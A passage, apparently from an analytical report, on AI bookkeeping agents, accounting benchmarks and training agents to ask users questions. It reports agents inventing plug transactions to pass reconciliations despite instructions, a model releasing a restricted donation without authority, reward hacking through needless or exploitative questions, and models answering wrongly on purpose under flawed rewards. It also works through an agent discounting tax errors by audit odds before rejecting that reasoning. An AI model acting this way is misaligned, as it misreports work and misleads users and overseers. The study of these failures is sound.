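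| Planted error | Found by the rules | Found by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery, with the date in a new format | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Leisure items on a travel receipt, reworded | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Purchase that earns no tax credit, reworded | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Private expense in the ledger, reworded | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Errors with their original wording | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

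The agent also raised 47 false flags, against 2 for the rules.

The agent's whole lead over the rules comes from the date errors. The rules were written for dates with slashes and couldn't read a stamp that gave the month by name. Without those 15 errors, the rules are ahead by R$927 per company, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the results don't show the agent can read meaning that the rules miss. That seems slightly harsh, since the agent found 20 of the 45 errors whose meaning they had put in different words, and the rules found none. However, the agent did best on the leisure receipts, which involved very little money.

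The date failure also deserves more weight than they give it. As they point out, one extra pattern would fix it, but real suppliers write dates in many ways, and these rules gave no warning when a date was unreadable. A better check would return "passed", "failed" or "couldn't read", and the agent could then handle only the third group. Nobody tested the stronger rules and the agent together on these documents, but judging by these figures, the combination would probably have beaten either alone.

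### May an agent count on not being audited?

In malha, a lower chance of an audit makes a missed judgement error cheaper. An agent could apply the same discount when deciding whether to ask its user. Suppose it is 90% sure that the photographer's $9,000 deposit was a loan. If it's wrong, the photographer owes $2,700 in tax and perhaps a $540 penalty. Even without the penalty, the expected loss is 0.10 × $2,700 = $270, which is more than the $5 cost of a question, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the IRS examines 1% of such returns. The photographer pays the tax and penalty, $3,240 in total, only if the IRS examines the return, so the expected cost falls to 0.10 × 0.01 × $3,240 = $3.24. That is less than $5, so the agent decides without asking.

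The discount affects what the agent records as well as when it asks. Even if the agent were 95% sure that the deposit was income, recording it as a loan would have an expected cost of only $30.78, while recording it as income would cost $2,700 in tax. An agent that minimised its user's expected payments would record a loan nearly every time. It would still be careful about overpayments, because those cost the photographer the full amount whether or not anyone examines the return.

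US rules forbid tax practitioners to use this reasoning in written advice. Under section 10.37 of Circular 230, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for written advice* (2014), they must give no weight to the chance that the IRS never examines the return, or that it does but misses the issue. Written advice includes electronic messages, and the section covers anything that affects a person's federal tax liability. The wording was the same on FindLaw in January 2025. The Tax Adviser's *IRS proposes new rules for tax professionals* reports that the Treasury and the IRS have proposed amendments to the circular.

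The section binds practitioners such as CPAs, not the photographer or the agent, and an agent that silently picks an account isn't giving written advice. But a CPA who sends the agent's analysis to a client is, so the CPA couldn't pass on a recommendation that relied on an audit being unlikely.

The principle also applies beyond the written advice that the rule covers. One commenter feared that a ban on considering audit risk in written advice would imply that spoken advice could consider it. The Treasury and the IRS replied in the Federal Register's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) that practitioners shouldn't consider audit risk in any form of advice. In the same revision, they dropped an earlier ban on considering whether a dispute might settle, because a client may need to know that.

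A company deciding how much to spend on checking its own books can reasonably count the odds that an error will be discovered, because this is a budget decision, not tax advice, and the odds affect what the company will pay. Theodoro and Theodoro use these odds to compare tools and leave readers to choose a probability. But their formula assigns no cost to unpaid tax that nobody discovers. A company that means to pay what it owes would count the tax in full and discount only the penalty. With a 15% chance of discovery, a missed R$10,000 of tax would then cost R$11,125 instead of R$2,625.

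The savings in the third study rise linearly with the probability of an audit, so we can extrapolate them to the case where an audit is certain. The agent's flags would then break even at about R$3,500 per false flag. Even at R$1,500 each, its 123 false flags would cost less than the nine errors it found would save. Much of the case against the flags therefore depends on errors escaping audit.

An agent should decide whether to ask by assuming that someone will examine the return. It still needn't ask about everything, because even if an audit is certain, the $38 café charge isn't worth a question that costs $5.

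## Agents closing company books with nobody to ask

A company that closes its books monthly starts each month from the previous month's balances, so an entry an agent gets wrong in January can still cause trouble in December. Several benchmarks test agents on company books with plenty of files and tools but no way to ask anyone at the company a question.

### A year of real books

In July 2025 the New York research group Penrose released AccountingBench, in which language models closed a real software company's books month by month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the company had millions of dollars in revenue and that Penrose compared the models' balances with a human CPA's. The data came from the company's payment processor, card provider, payroll system and bank, according to a team member's launch post on the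 forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage.

Tammy Lee (2025) notes in a summary for accounting clients that some models couldn't close even one month. The strongest, Claude 4 and Grok 4, finished the first month within 1% of the CPA's balances. Over the year, balances drifted more than 15% from the CPA's, or about half a million dollars. An extra 1% a month would total only 12% over a year, so the later months must have gone worse than the first. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the best run, so a typical run was probably less accurate.

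These models are long out of date, and newer ones might well last longer, but their mistakes weren't mainly arithmetic slips. Before moving on to the next month, a model had to reconcile the accounts by comparing each ledger balance with the bank's and finding the transactions that explained any difference. When a model couldn't explain the difference, it sometimes invented a transaction or pulled in an unrelated one of the right size. In the Hacker News discussion that frontpage mirrors, a reader pointed out that one agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

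Penrose had told the models not to do this. A team member said in the same discussion that the instruction helped at first but that the models eventually ignored it. Human bookkeepers also force reconciliations, often enough that accountants have a name for the result, a "plug entry".

Memory limits don't fully explain the problem either, because the team cleared each model's working context every month and let it look up its earlier decisions. In one case, the ledger's starting balance for a bank account differed from the bank's figure by more than $100,000. When faced with discrepancies like that, the models tended to do nothing or to enter the new month's data without removing duplicates. Both responses left the next month's books in a worse state.

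### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose a customer pays a small software company $12,000 in January for finished work. The payment appears in both the payment processor's records and the bank's, and the agent enters it twice. The ledger now shows $12,000 more in the bank than there is.

| Month | What the agent does | Bank reconciliation | Error in profit for the year so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Enters the payment twice and explains the extra $12,000 as a deposit still on its way | Passes | $12,000 too high |
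| February | Sees that no deposit has arrived and invents a $12,000 payment to a contractor | Passes | None |
| March | Finds the contractor in February's books, expects another bill, and records $12,000 as owed | Passes | $12,000 too low |

The agent's explanation in January is plausible because deposits often take a few days to arrive. In February, every genuine entry is correct but the books still don't match the bank, so the agent searches February's entries for a mistake it made in January. After it invents the contractor, the bank balance and year-to-date profit are both right, even though the ledger contains a fictitious sale and a fictitious cost. By March, the company appears to owe money to someone who has never worked for it.

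In January the agent could have fixed this alone by comparing the two records' reference numbers. In February it should have reported the missing deposit and asked about it: "January's books show a $12,000 deposit on its way, but it hasn't arrived. Did this customer pay once or twice?" If the $12,000 difference is left unexplained, in a suspense account if necessary, an accountant can at least see where to look.

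The reconciliation in this example compares only totals. If the software also required every payment in the ledger to match its own line on a bank statement, it would have caught the invented payment to the contractor, because the bank never sent any money. That check is probably a better safeguard than another instruction not to cheat.

One answer can settle many entries, as with the photographer's weekly café charges, so the agent should ask early. A question about a new supplier can prevent a year of repeated mistakes if the agent asks in January, but may correct only one invoice if it waits until December.

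An agent can sometimes check earlier entries instead of asking. In AccountingBench, Claude recorded a web hosting bill as a software subscription, when it belonged with the direct costs of providing the company's product. One Hacker News reader objected that a real accountant would ask the owner what the supplier does. The team replied that it had given the models eight months of earlier transactions, which showed how the company treated hosting bills. The model didn't need to ask in that case, but earlier entries are a reliable guide only if they are correct, and by March the invented contractor also looks like a precedent.

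### Harder tasks and newer models

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test than AccountingBench and came out a year later. Mercor, which recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI, made it with the finance software company Ramp. Its 160 tasks are set in ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. For each task, the agent gets a short request like one an accountant would receive at work and has to find about seven relevant files itself. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks, planted contradictions in the files, and wrote an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria for marking each answer.

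The researchers ran nine models eight times on every task. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once in eight attempts, the most of any model, but no model got more than 2.6% entirely right all eight times. The models would score somewhat higher on ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly.

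Scores have risen quickly since then. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, which are too close to rank reliably. The test now has 100 tasks and averages four attempts instead of three, so some of the rise may come from the change in tasks. Even the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

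Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 poor attempts by the three models that led the original table. None failed because the model misused a tool. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, usually after it had found the right documents. In seven attempts, the model worked out a correct figure but later dropped or contradicted it.

Spending more on computing didn't reliably fix this. With a limit of $50 per task, Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 and scored less than four points above Muse Spark 1.1, which spent $5.25. Within a given budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because hard tasks take more work. An agent that has already spent several times its usual amount on one entry could take that as a sign that a $5 question would be the cheaper way to continue.

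### A $15,000 donation

In one of the failed attempts, Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000. A restricted balance is money that a donor gave for a particular purpose, and the nonprofit must keep it apart from its general funds until it has used the money for that purpose or the donor agrees to a change. Releasing the balance records that the restriction no longer applies. The task required written authorization from the donor, but Fable 5 accepted a program director's report instead.

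The paper gives only that outline, so suppose the $15,000 was for a summer reading program, and in the report the program director describes the program as finished and suggests spending the remaining money on rent. The agent should have noticed who wrote the report. The director works for the nonprofit and can say what happened in the program, but can't give permission on the donor's behalf. The agent may be right that the donor wouldn't mind, but the rule requires the donor's written agreement.

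The agent should first search the files for a letter or email from the donor. If it finds none, it should ask whoever runs the nonprofit's finances:

"The program director suggests using the remaining $15,000 from the reading grant for rent. I can't find anything from the donor that allows this. Has the donor agreed in writing? If so, could you attach the letter? Until then I'll keep the money restricted."

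The agent should not send this question to the program director, who has already made their view clear. It also should not ask anyone "Can I release the $15,000?", because that makes it easy to say yes without the letter.

At the $60 an hour used earlier, five minutes of the finance manager's time costs $5. If the manager then needs half an hour to write to the donor, the total is $35. If the agent doesn't ask, the nonprofit might spend the money on rent and have to repay all $15,000. The agent should therefore ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure that written permission exists. Even if an auditor would probably catch the mistake, reducing the average loss to $1,500, the threshold would still be about 97.7%. Waiting does almost no harm here, because the agent can release the money next week just as easily, whereas it is hard to recover once spent on rent.

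### What an end-to-end score can't measure

Fable 5 couldn't have sent that message, because APEX-Accounting has nobody to receive it. Benchek and colleagues left out every task that needs a human partway through, and they list this among the test's limitations. Leaving those tasks out, they write, removes "a skill that real staff accountants exercise constantly", which is knowing when to ask and when to proceed on an assumption. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in the launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

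The researchers also checked that each task could be solved from the files alone and had a single defensible answer. If those checks worked, an agent that finds and understands every relevant file will never meet an unclear entry. The test can still show whether an agent refuses to act without proper authority. In the donation task, for example, an agent could have kept the money restricted and explained what was missing.

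If an agent overlooks a file, however, an entry can be unclear to it even though the answer exists. Suppose the photographer's $9,000 deposit appeared in a test like this, and an agent that missed the loan agreement thought there was a 60% chance that the money was income. If it always picks the likelier treatment in such cases, it will earn the mark 60% of the time. If it writes "I can't tell without a loan agreement", it will probably earn nothing. The test would therefore probably reward guessing, even though in the photographer's actual books a guess has an expected cost of 0.40 × $2,700 = $1,080 and a question costs $5.

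The grader, another language model, reads the task, the criterion and the final answer, but not the agent's steps. It therefore gives the same mark whether the agent assumed a figure or traced it to a signed contract.

Running each task eight times reveals some of this luck. If an agent's guesses varied independently and were right 60% of the time, it would get the entry right at least once in eight attempts more than 99.9% of the time, but in all eight less than 2% of the time. The all-eight score is therefore a much better guide to whether an agent is guessing. But it won't reveal an agent that makes the same lucky assumption every time, such as treating every large deposit as income in a test where none is a loan.

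Mercor's grader now also marks down answers that hedge across several possibilities, and the new version of its test for bankers, consultants and lawyers "no longer rewards noncommittal answers" (Mercor, 2026). This makes sense, because an agent could otherwise list five totals and get credit for the right one. But a bookkeeping agent that writes "$2,700 of tax if this is income, nothing if it's a loan, and the cousin's agreement would settle it" has also given more than one answer. To treat that agent fairly, a grader would have to check whether it had named the fact that decides which answer is right. Tests that give the agent a simulated person to ask can measure this more directly.

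### Entries that balance in the wrong account

One of APEX-Accounting's published sample tasks shows that agreement between two records can be weak evidence that they are right. When a law firm pays a client's costs and expects to recover the money later, it should record the payment as money the client owes. The agent has to check whether the firm did this. The firm's list of such payments and its ledger both showed a balance of $0. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the two matched and that the ledger needed no adjustment.

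But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as its own expenses, when it was entitled to recover them from a client. The fees were missing from both records, so the records agreed. Muse Spark 1.1 had found the bills but hadn't opened the addendum that allowed the firm to recover the cost. It met 11 of the 24 criteria, many of them by correctly confirming that totals matched.

The best measurements of this problem come from Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*. They took 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven real organizations and had 12 models reconstruct the journal entry that each organization had recorded. The models saw the amounts, the wallets, the other party where known, and the organization's full list of accounts, but not the entry itself. This table averages the models' results, using each model's best-scoring attempt out of three:

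| Part of the entry | Agreement with the recorded entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity of cryptocurrency | 100.0% |
| Debit or credit side | 98.1% |
| Amount in ordinary currency | 97.8% |
| Account on which the treatment depends | 56.3% |

The models almost always identified the amount and direction of a transaction correctly, but they often failed to identify its purpose. A typical task had 569 accounts to choose from, and the right one could depend on which of the company's trading strategies had earned the money, or on whether the wallet at the other end belonged to a sister company. The most successful model, Kimi K3, produced a fully acceptable entry for only 56.78% of transactions in three attempts.

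Some of those failures may not be real mistakes. The answer key is what each organization recorded, which Khattab and colleagues note isn't necessarily the ideal treatment. Their grading can also reject an entry for combining two lines into one with the same net amount. So 56.3% measures how often the models matched a company's own practice, and a careful accountant new to the company might not match it every time either. That is a reason for an agent to ask, because the company's staff know its private conventions and a model can't work them out from general knowledge.

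The same weakness appears with ordinary transactions. According to Public Accountant, the accounting software company Digits tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and none chose the right account more than 70% of the time. Digits had an interest in the result because it was comparing the models with its own product, which it reports did better. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

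Double-entry bookkeeping can't catch these errors. If $10,000 arrives in a company's wallet, the agent adds $10,000 to the wallet's account and records the same amount in a second account. In a ledger with 569 accounts, the entry balances with any of the other 568. Profit rises by $10,000 if the agent chooses a sales account but doesn't change if it chooses a loan account. The wallet's balance is right in both cases, so reconciling it won't reveal the error either.

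Passing a check supports a judgement only if a wrong judgement would probably fail it. Balancing the ledger catches a missing half of an entry, and reconciling the bank account catches a missing payment. To test whether the $10,000 was a loan, the agent needs a loan agreement, a repayment, or an answer from someone who knows. When it reports that the books are closed, it should list the large entries it assigned to accounts by inference, next to the checks that passed. Otherwise the owner may take "all accounts reconciled" to mean that somebody has confirmed what the money was for.

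## Training and testing agents to ask

In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI, released *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which gives agents somebody to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve and hid some of the necessary information. Half the tasks are software repairs, and half require a database query that answers a question. None involves bookkeeping, but the benchmark measures how well agents ask for missing information, which the accounting tests do not.

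### Gaps that appear during the work

The 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictory, like a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. The researchers rejected any gap that an experienced engineer could fill with a common default. They also kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without help.

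An agent usually has to start work before it can notice a gap. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could ask questions but couldn't look at the database, and 61% when it could look. Similarly, the photographer's agent can't tell that the $9,000 deposit is unclear until it has read both the cousin's text and the unpaid invoice.

A language model simulates the person who answers. It compares each question with a list of items missing from the task. If the question targets one of these items, the agent receives the exact answer. If it targets none of them or is too broad, the agent receives the words "irrelevant question".

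Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Gap recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

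The table gives the original results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
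| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

These falls make the agents' asking look worse than it is, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. If an agent finds each gap with probability 61%, independently, it finds all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. In a year of bookkeeping, by contrast, an agent that misses one entry in four still gets the other three right, and how much the miss matters depends on which entry it was.

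The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Gemini asked about many gaps in the database tasks but often too vaguely. According to Scale's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of one class of failures. That was nine of 20 failures, in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20, so the pattern may be real, but the sample is tiny.

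### What the leaderboard ranks

Scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard have risen sharply since April. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score, 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.33, a gap too small to rank one above the other. GPT-6 Astra has 65.32.

The leaderboard scores are percentages of tasks solved, not Ask-F1 scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 4.33 is close to the 4% of all tasks it solved in the paper, where its Ask-F1 was 28%. The ranking therefore doesn't penalise needless questions, and a leading model might be asking twice as many questions as it should.

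Some of the rise probably comes from changes to how Scale runs the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper and 38.33% on the leaderboard. Developers could also have trained on the two-thirds of the tasks that are public. Even so, the best models on the leaderboard now solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is out of date.

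Being good at accounting doesn't seem to guarantee that an agent asks well. Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 score within about a point of each other on APEX-Accounting, which gives them nobody to ask. On HiL-Bench, which tests asking, they score 62.00, 50.33 and 77.33 respectively. The two tests may run the models at different settings, but a firm that chooses a bookkeeping agent by its accounting score could easily pick one that asks badly.

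Instructions can also affect how often an agent asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial programming agents. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, initially solved 7% of tasks and asked roughly one question every two attempts. The researchers then told it that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, and gave it a new tool for asking. It then averaged 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53% of tasks. Claude Code hardly responded to the same wording. It improved more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from existing code, but it still solved at most 15% of tasks.

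Neither instruction would suit a bookkeeper. An agent that must ask will ask about the $38 café charge, and one that may not infer anything from earlier entries will ask every month what the photographer's phone bill is for.

### Paying a model to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model to ask, using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a formula gives each attempt a score called a reward, and the model gradually becomes more likely to do what earned high rewards. Their formula has these parts:

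- +0.3 for each question that targets a gap.
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered.
- At the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent found.

For example, an agent that finds three of four gaps and asks one irrelevant question earns 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent then solves the task.

Under this formula, in a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss scores −0.1. Asking therefore raises the score on average whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. That threshold is sensible when one missed gap ruins the task, but in a ledger with hundreds of small doubtful charges it would lead to a very large number of questions.

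The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 new tasks of each type. *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's own site, gives the results in a chart:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the other type | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

After agents were trained on the same type of task they were tested on, the share they solved rose from 11% to 24% for database tasks and from 1% to 7% for software tasks. With 30 test tasks of each type, that is about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

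The transfer between task types is the most encouraging result for bookkeeping, because it suggests that a model could learn much of this skill from tasks unrelated to tax. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But the same simulated person answered the questions in both types of task, so the model may have partly learned to phrase questions in a way that this simulated person accepts. Testing with real users would show how much of the gain comes from that.

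Rewarding an agent for asking doesn't always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained to serve customers who leave out details. When a detail such as an identifier was missing, the trained agent already asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. Adding bonuses for asking made no difference to success on new tasks. The agent had trouble knowing which requirement of the task was still open. A bookkeeping agent might likewise ask for a missing receipt but not realise that the deduction also depends on who attended the lunch.

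### How rewards for asking go wrong

An agent may learn to ask in order to avoid blame. If its reward falls for wrong entries it makes alone but not for wrong entries the user approved, its best policy is to get approval for everything. A software maker has the same incentive if its guarantee excludes errors in information the user supplied.

Agents can also learn to ask needless questions because the scoring rewards them. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned during training to ask needless clarifying questions because the small AI judge that set its rewards scored them highly. A stronger judge was harder to exploit. An F1 score is also only a partial defence. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for matching human critics' points wrote far too many critiques. When the developers switched to an F1 score, the model instead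 repeated identical critiques after long training. HiL-Bench guards against this kind of repetition by penalising repeated questions.

*Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to question simulated patients. During training, people read about 50 highly rewarded conversations a day to look for tricks that raised the model's score without improving the conversation. Early on, they found it repeating sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. Anyone training a bookkeeping agent should also read its highly rewarded conversations, because similar tricks would show up there.

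A model can also fail in the opposite way, by never asking. Under Scale's formula, silence scores zero and a bad question scores −0.1, so a model whose early questions are nearly all bad could learn to stay silent before it learns to ask well. Training it to copy good examples may not be enough to make it start asking. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a model trained only on examples gave better answers but never asked a question. It learned to ask during reinforcement learning, and removing one reward, an asymmetric bonus, sharply reduced its questions about ambiguous requests.

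Agents can also learn to ask questions that work only on the simulated user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user revealed the next hidden detail whenever the agent asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", so the agent learned to keep asking it. A real photographer would say no, because they don't know what the agent needs. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed the problem.

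*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a less visible version of this problem. An agent trained with a simulated user whose wording hardly varied earned higher rewards in training, but its actual competence fell as it adapted to that user's quirks. Varying the wording more helped. For bookkeeping, it probably matters more to vary what simulated users know, since an agent trained only with users who remember everything has no reason to learn to ask for documents.

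### Training a model to know how sure it is

Developers can train a model to report its confidence accurately, rather than rewarding it for asking questions, and use the expected-cost rule to decide when it should ask. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages accurate reporting because it typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 10% sure therefore earns more reward on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

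*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer, much as some models noticed contradictory tax facts only when told to check for them.

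Tülu's developers published a version of their models from each stage of training, which helps show where abstention declined. It fell after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. But for questions with missing context, which are the most like an unexplained receipt, it had already dropped sharply when the model was learning from examples. So changing the final reward may not be enough if the examples never show anyone asking for a missing fact.

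The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the HiL-Bench scores suggest that newer ones handle missing information much better. But a prompt that described when to abstain made even these older models, both ordinary and reasoning, abstain more often.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

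correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when it reports a confidence of q = p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

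They trained a small model on questions that require combining several passages, after removing some of the passages. With the ordinary reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the ordinary reward and 40 for the untrained model. That is a big improvement, but an agent whose confidence is off by 21 points can't be trusted with a $9,000 deposit, so it would also need training on bookkeeping entries.

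The choice of formula affects whether a model benefits from answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose we replace the Brier score with another standard forecast score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and reports 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. It would do better to give an absurd answer with almost no confidence, which earns about zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under badly designed rewards. The Brier formula has the same flaw if its squared term counts for more than the correct answer does. A developer who doubles that term to emphasize calibration could end up with a bookkeeping agent that deliberately miscodes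 difficult entries.

Tan and colleagues also discuss a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes answering better than abstaining only when confidence is above t. If we set t to the asking threshold, 1 − c/L, the penalty becomes L/c − 1, which is 1.28 for the café charge and 539 for the deposit. In principle, a developer could train an agent directly on these penalties, but a rare penalty of 539 would overwhelm everything else the model was learning. The developer would also have to fix c in advance, although users value their time differently.

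It seems better to train the model's confidence and calculate the dollar amounts separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends confidence training to the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which might help when doubt in one isn't reflected in the other.

### Stopping partway through

An agent can also update its confidence while it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proposes this for a small model that can hand an unfinished answer to a larger one. As the small model writes, a program estimates the probability that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word.

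Each signal updates the estimated chance of success by Bayes' rule. Suppose the estimate starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model then gives a signal that is half as common in successful answers as in failed ones. The odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a chance of about 43%. The model hands over when the estimate falls below a threshold that accounts for what further signals might reveal.

Most of the evidence comes from a simulation in which the author chose how the signals behave. With nearly equal computing, this method got 96.0% of answers right and a simple cutoff on a single signal got 91.0%, but the cutoff reached 95.6% with slightly more computing. When the author made 30% of the failing cases look like successes by giving them confident signals, the method's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often even though it needed more.

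The one test on real models covered 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone. When it handed 37% of tasks to a larger model, usually early, the success rate rose to 74.7% with about the same amount of computation. This test used a simpler fixed threshold instead of the full method. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong.

The most useful result for bookkeeping limits the harm from poor calibration. If the agent uses the threshold at which the two options cost the same, its average extra cost is at most L times the average error in its confidence. An average error of two percentage points could cost up to $54 on the $9,000 deposit, but at most 23 cents on the café charge. Developers should therefore check calibration on large entries separately.

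### Counting dollars instead of gaps

HiL-Bench can count all gaps equally because missing any one of them ruins the task. In bookkeeping, some gaps cost much more than others. Suppose the photographer's records have one gap that will cost $2,700 if the agent doesn't ask about it, and four that will cost $10 each. A question costs $5.

| What the agent asks about | Ask-F1 | Scale's training reward | Cost to the photographer |
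|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $2,740 |
| The four small gaps | 0.89 | 2.0 | $2,720 |
| The large gap | 0.33 | 0.5 | $45 |
| All five | 1.00 | 2.5 | $25 |

The agent that asks about the four small gaps has perfect precision and 80% recall but saves the photographer only $20. Training on Scale's reward would favour it four to one over the agent that asks about the one large gap.

Weighting recall by dollars would rank those two agents correctly, but it would still leave out the cost of each question. If the small gaps were worth $3 each, asking only about the large one would cost the user $17, while asking about all five would cost $25. Any form of recall would still give asking about all five the higher score. It is simpler to score the agent by the total cost to the user.

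### A year of entries

A bookkeeping test could give the agent a year's records, released day by day, and a simulated user who can answer questions. Each entry would have one of three labels:

- *Decide*, for an entry the agent should settle alone.
- *Hold*, for one it should keep for the next monthly list.
- *Ask*, for one that can't wait.

The labels have to reflect the evidence available at the time, not the true answer. Guessing about a $9,000 deposit is a mistake even if the guess turns out to be correct. Labels can also change over time. The same deposit would be labeled *hold* in February and *ask* shortly before the April tax payment.

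The score would be the loss from errors still uncorrected when the return is filed, plus any cost of delay, the user's time and any expert's fees. The labels would only help developers find out what went wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 invented entries: 950 labelled *decide*, with an average expected loss of 20 cents each; 40 labelled *hold*, at $8; and 10 labelled *ask*, at $150. The user can settle 80% of the questions. As before, a separate question costs $11, and a monthly list costs $10 plus $1 for each question on it.

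| Agent's policy | Uncorrected loss | User's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | $2,010 | $0 | $2,010 |
| Asks about everything at once | $402 | $11,000 | $11,402 |
| Asks only about the ten urgent entries | $810 | $110 | $920 |
| Follows the labels | $554 | $270 | $824 |

In this example, asking about the ten urgent entries provides most of the benefit. The agent that never asks would score 95% on a test that measured only the percentage of correct labels.

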